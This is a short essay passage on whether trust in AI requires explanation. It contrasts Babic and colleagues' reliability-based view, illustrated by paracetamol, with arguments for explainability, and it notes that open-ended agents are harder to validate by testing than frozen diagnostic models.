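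Babic and colleagues think that trust doesn't require an explanation. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it relieves pain, because clinical trials and regulators provide good evidence that it is safe and works. An explanation isn't enough for trust either. If a simple, readable program for allocating donated organs marked down patients who drive red sports cars, people who understood it would trust it less. Babic and colleagues propose that people can trust a reliable model whose effects are ethically justifiable, even if nobody can explain it. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) also doesn't require a full account of a model's workings, but argues that people who use an AI system should be able to explain the decisions they base on it. By contrast, Buijsman (2026) argues for requiring explainability in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require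 AI Explainability*.

The comparison with paracetamol shows when Babic and colleagues are likely to be right. A trial of the drug helps predict how next year's patients will respond because the molecule stays the same and human bodies are alike. A hospital could similarly test a frozen model that reads one kind of X-ray, and good results would be a reason to use it without an explanation, as long as the patients and machines stayed similar. This kind of testing is much harder for an agent that does open-ended tasks with changing tools and whose maker will replace it in a few months. The hospital can't inspect a new doctor's brain either, but it has long experience of how doctors with her training behave, and nobody has comparable experience of the agent.
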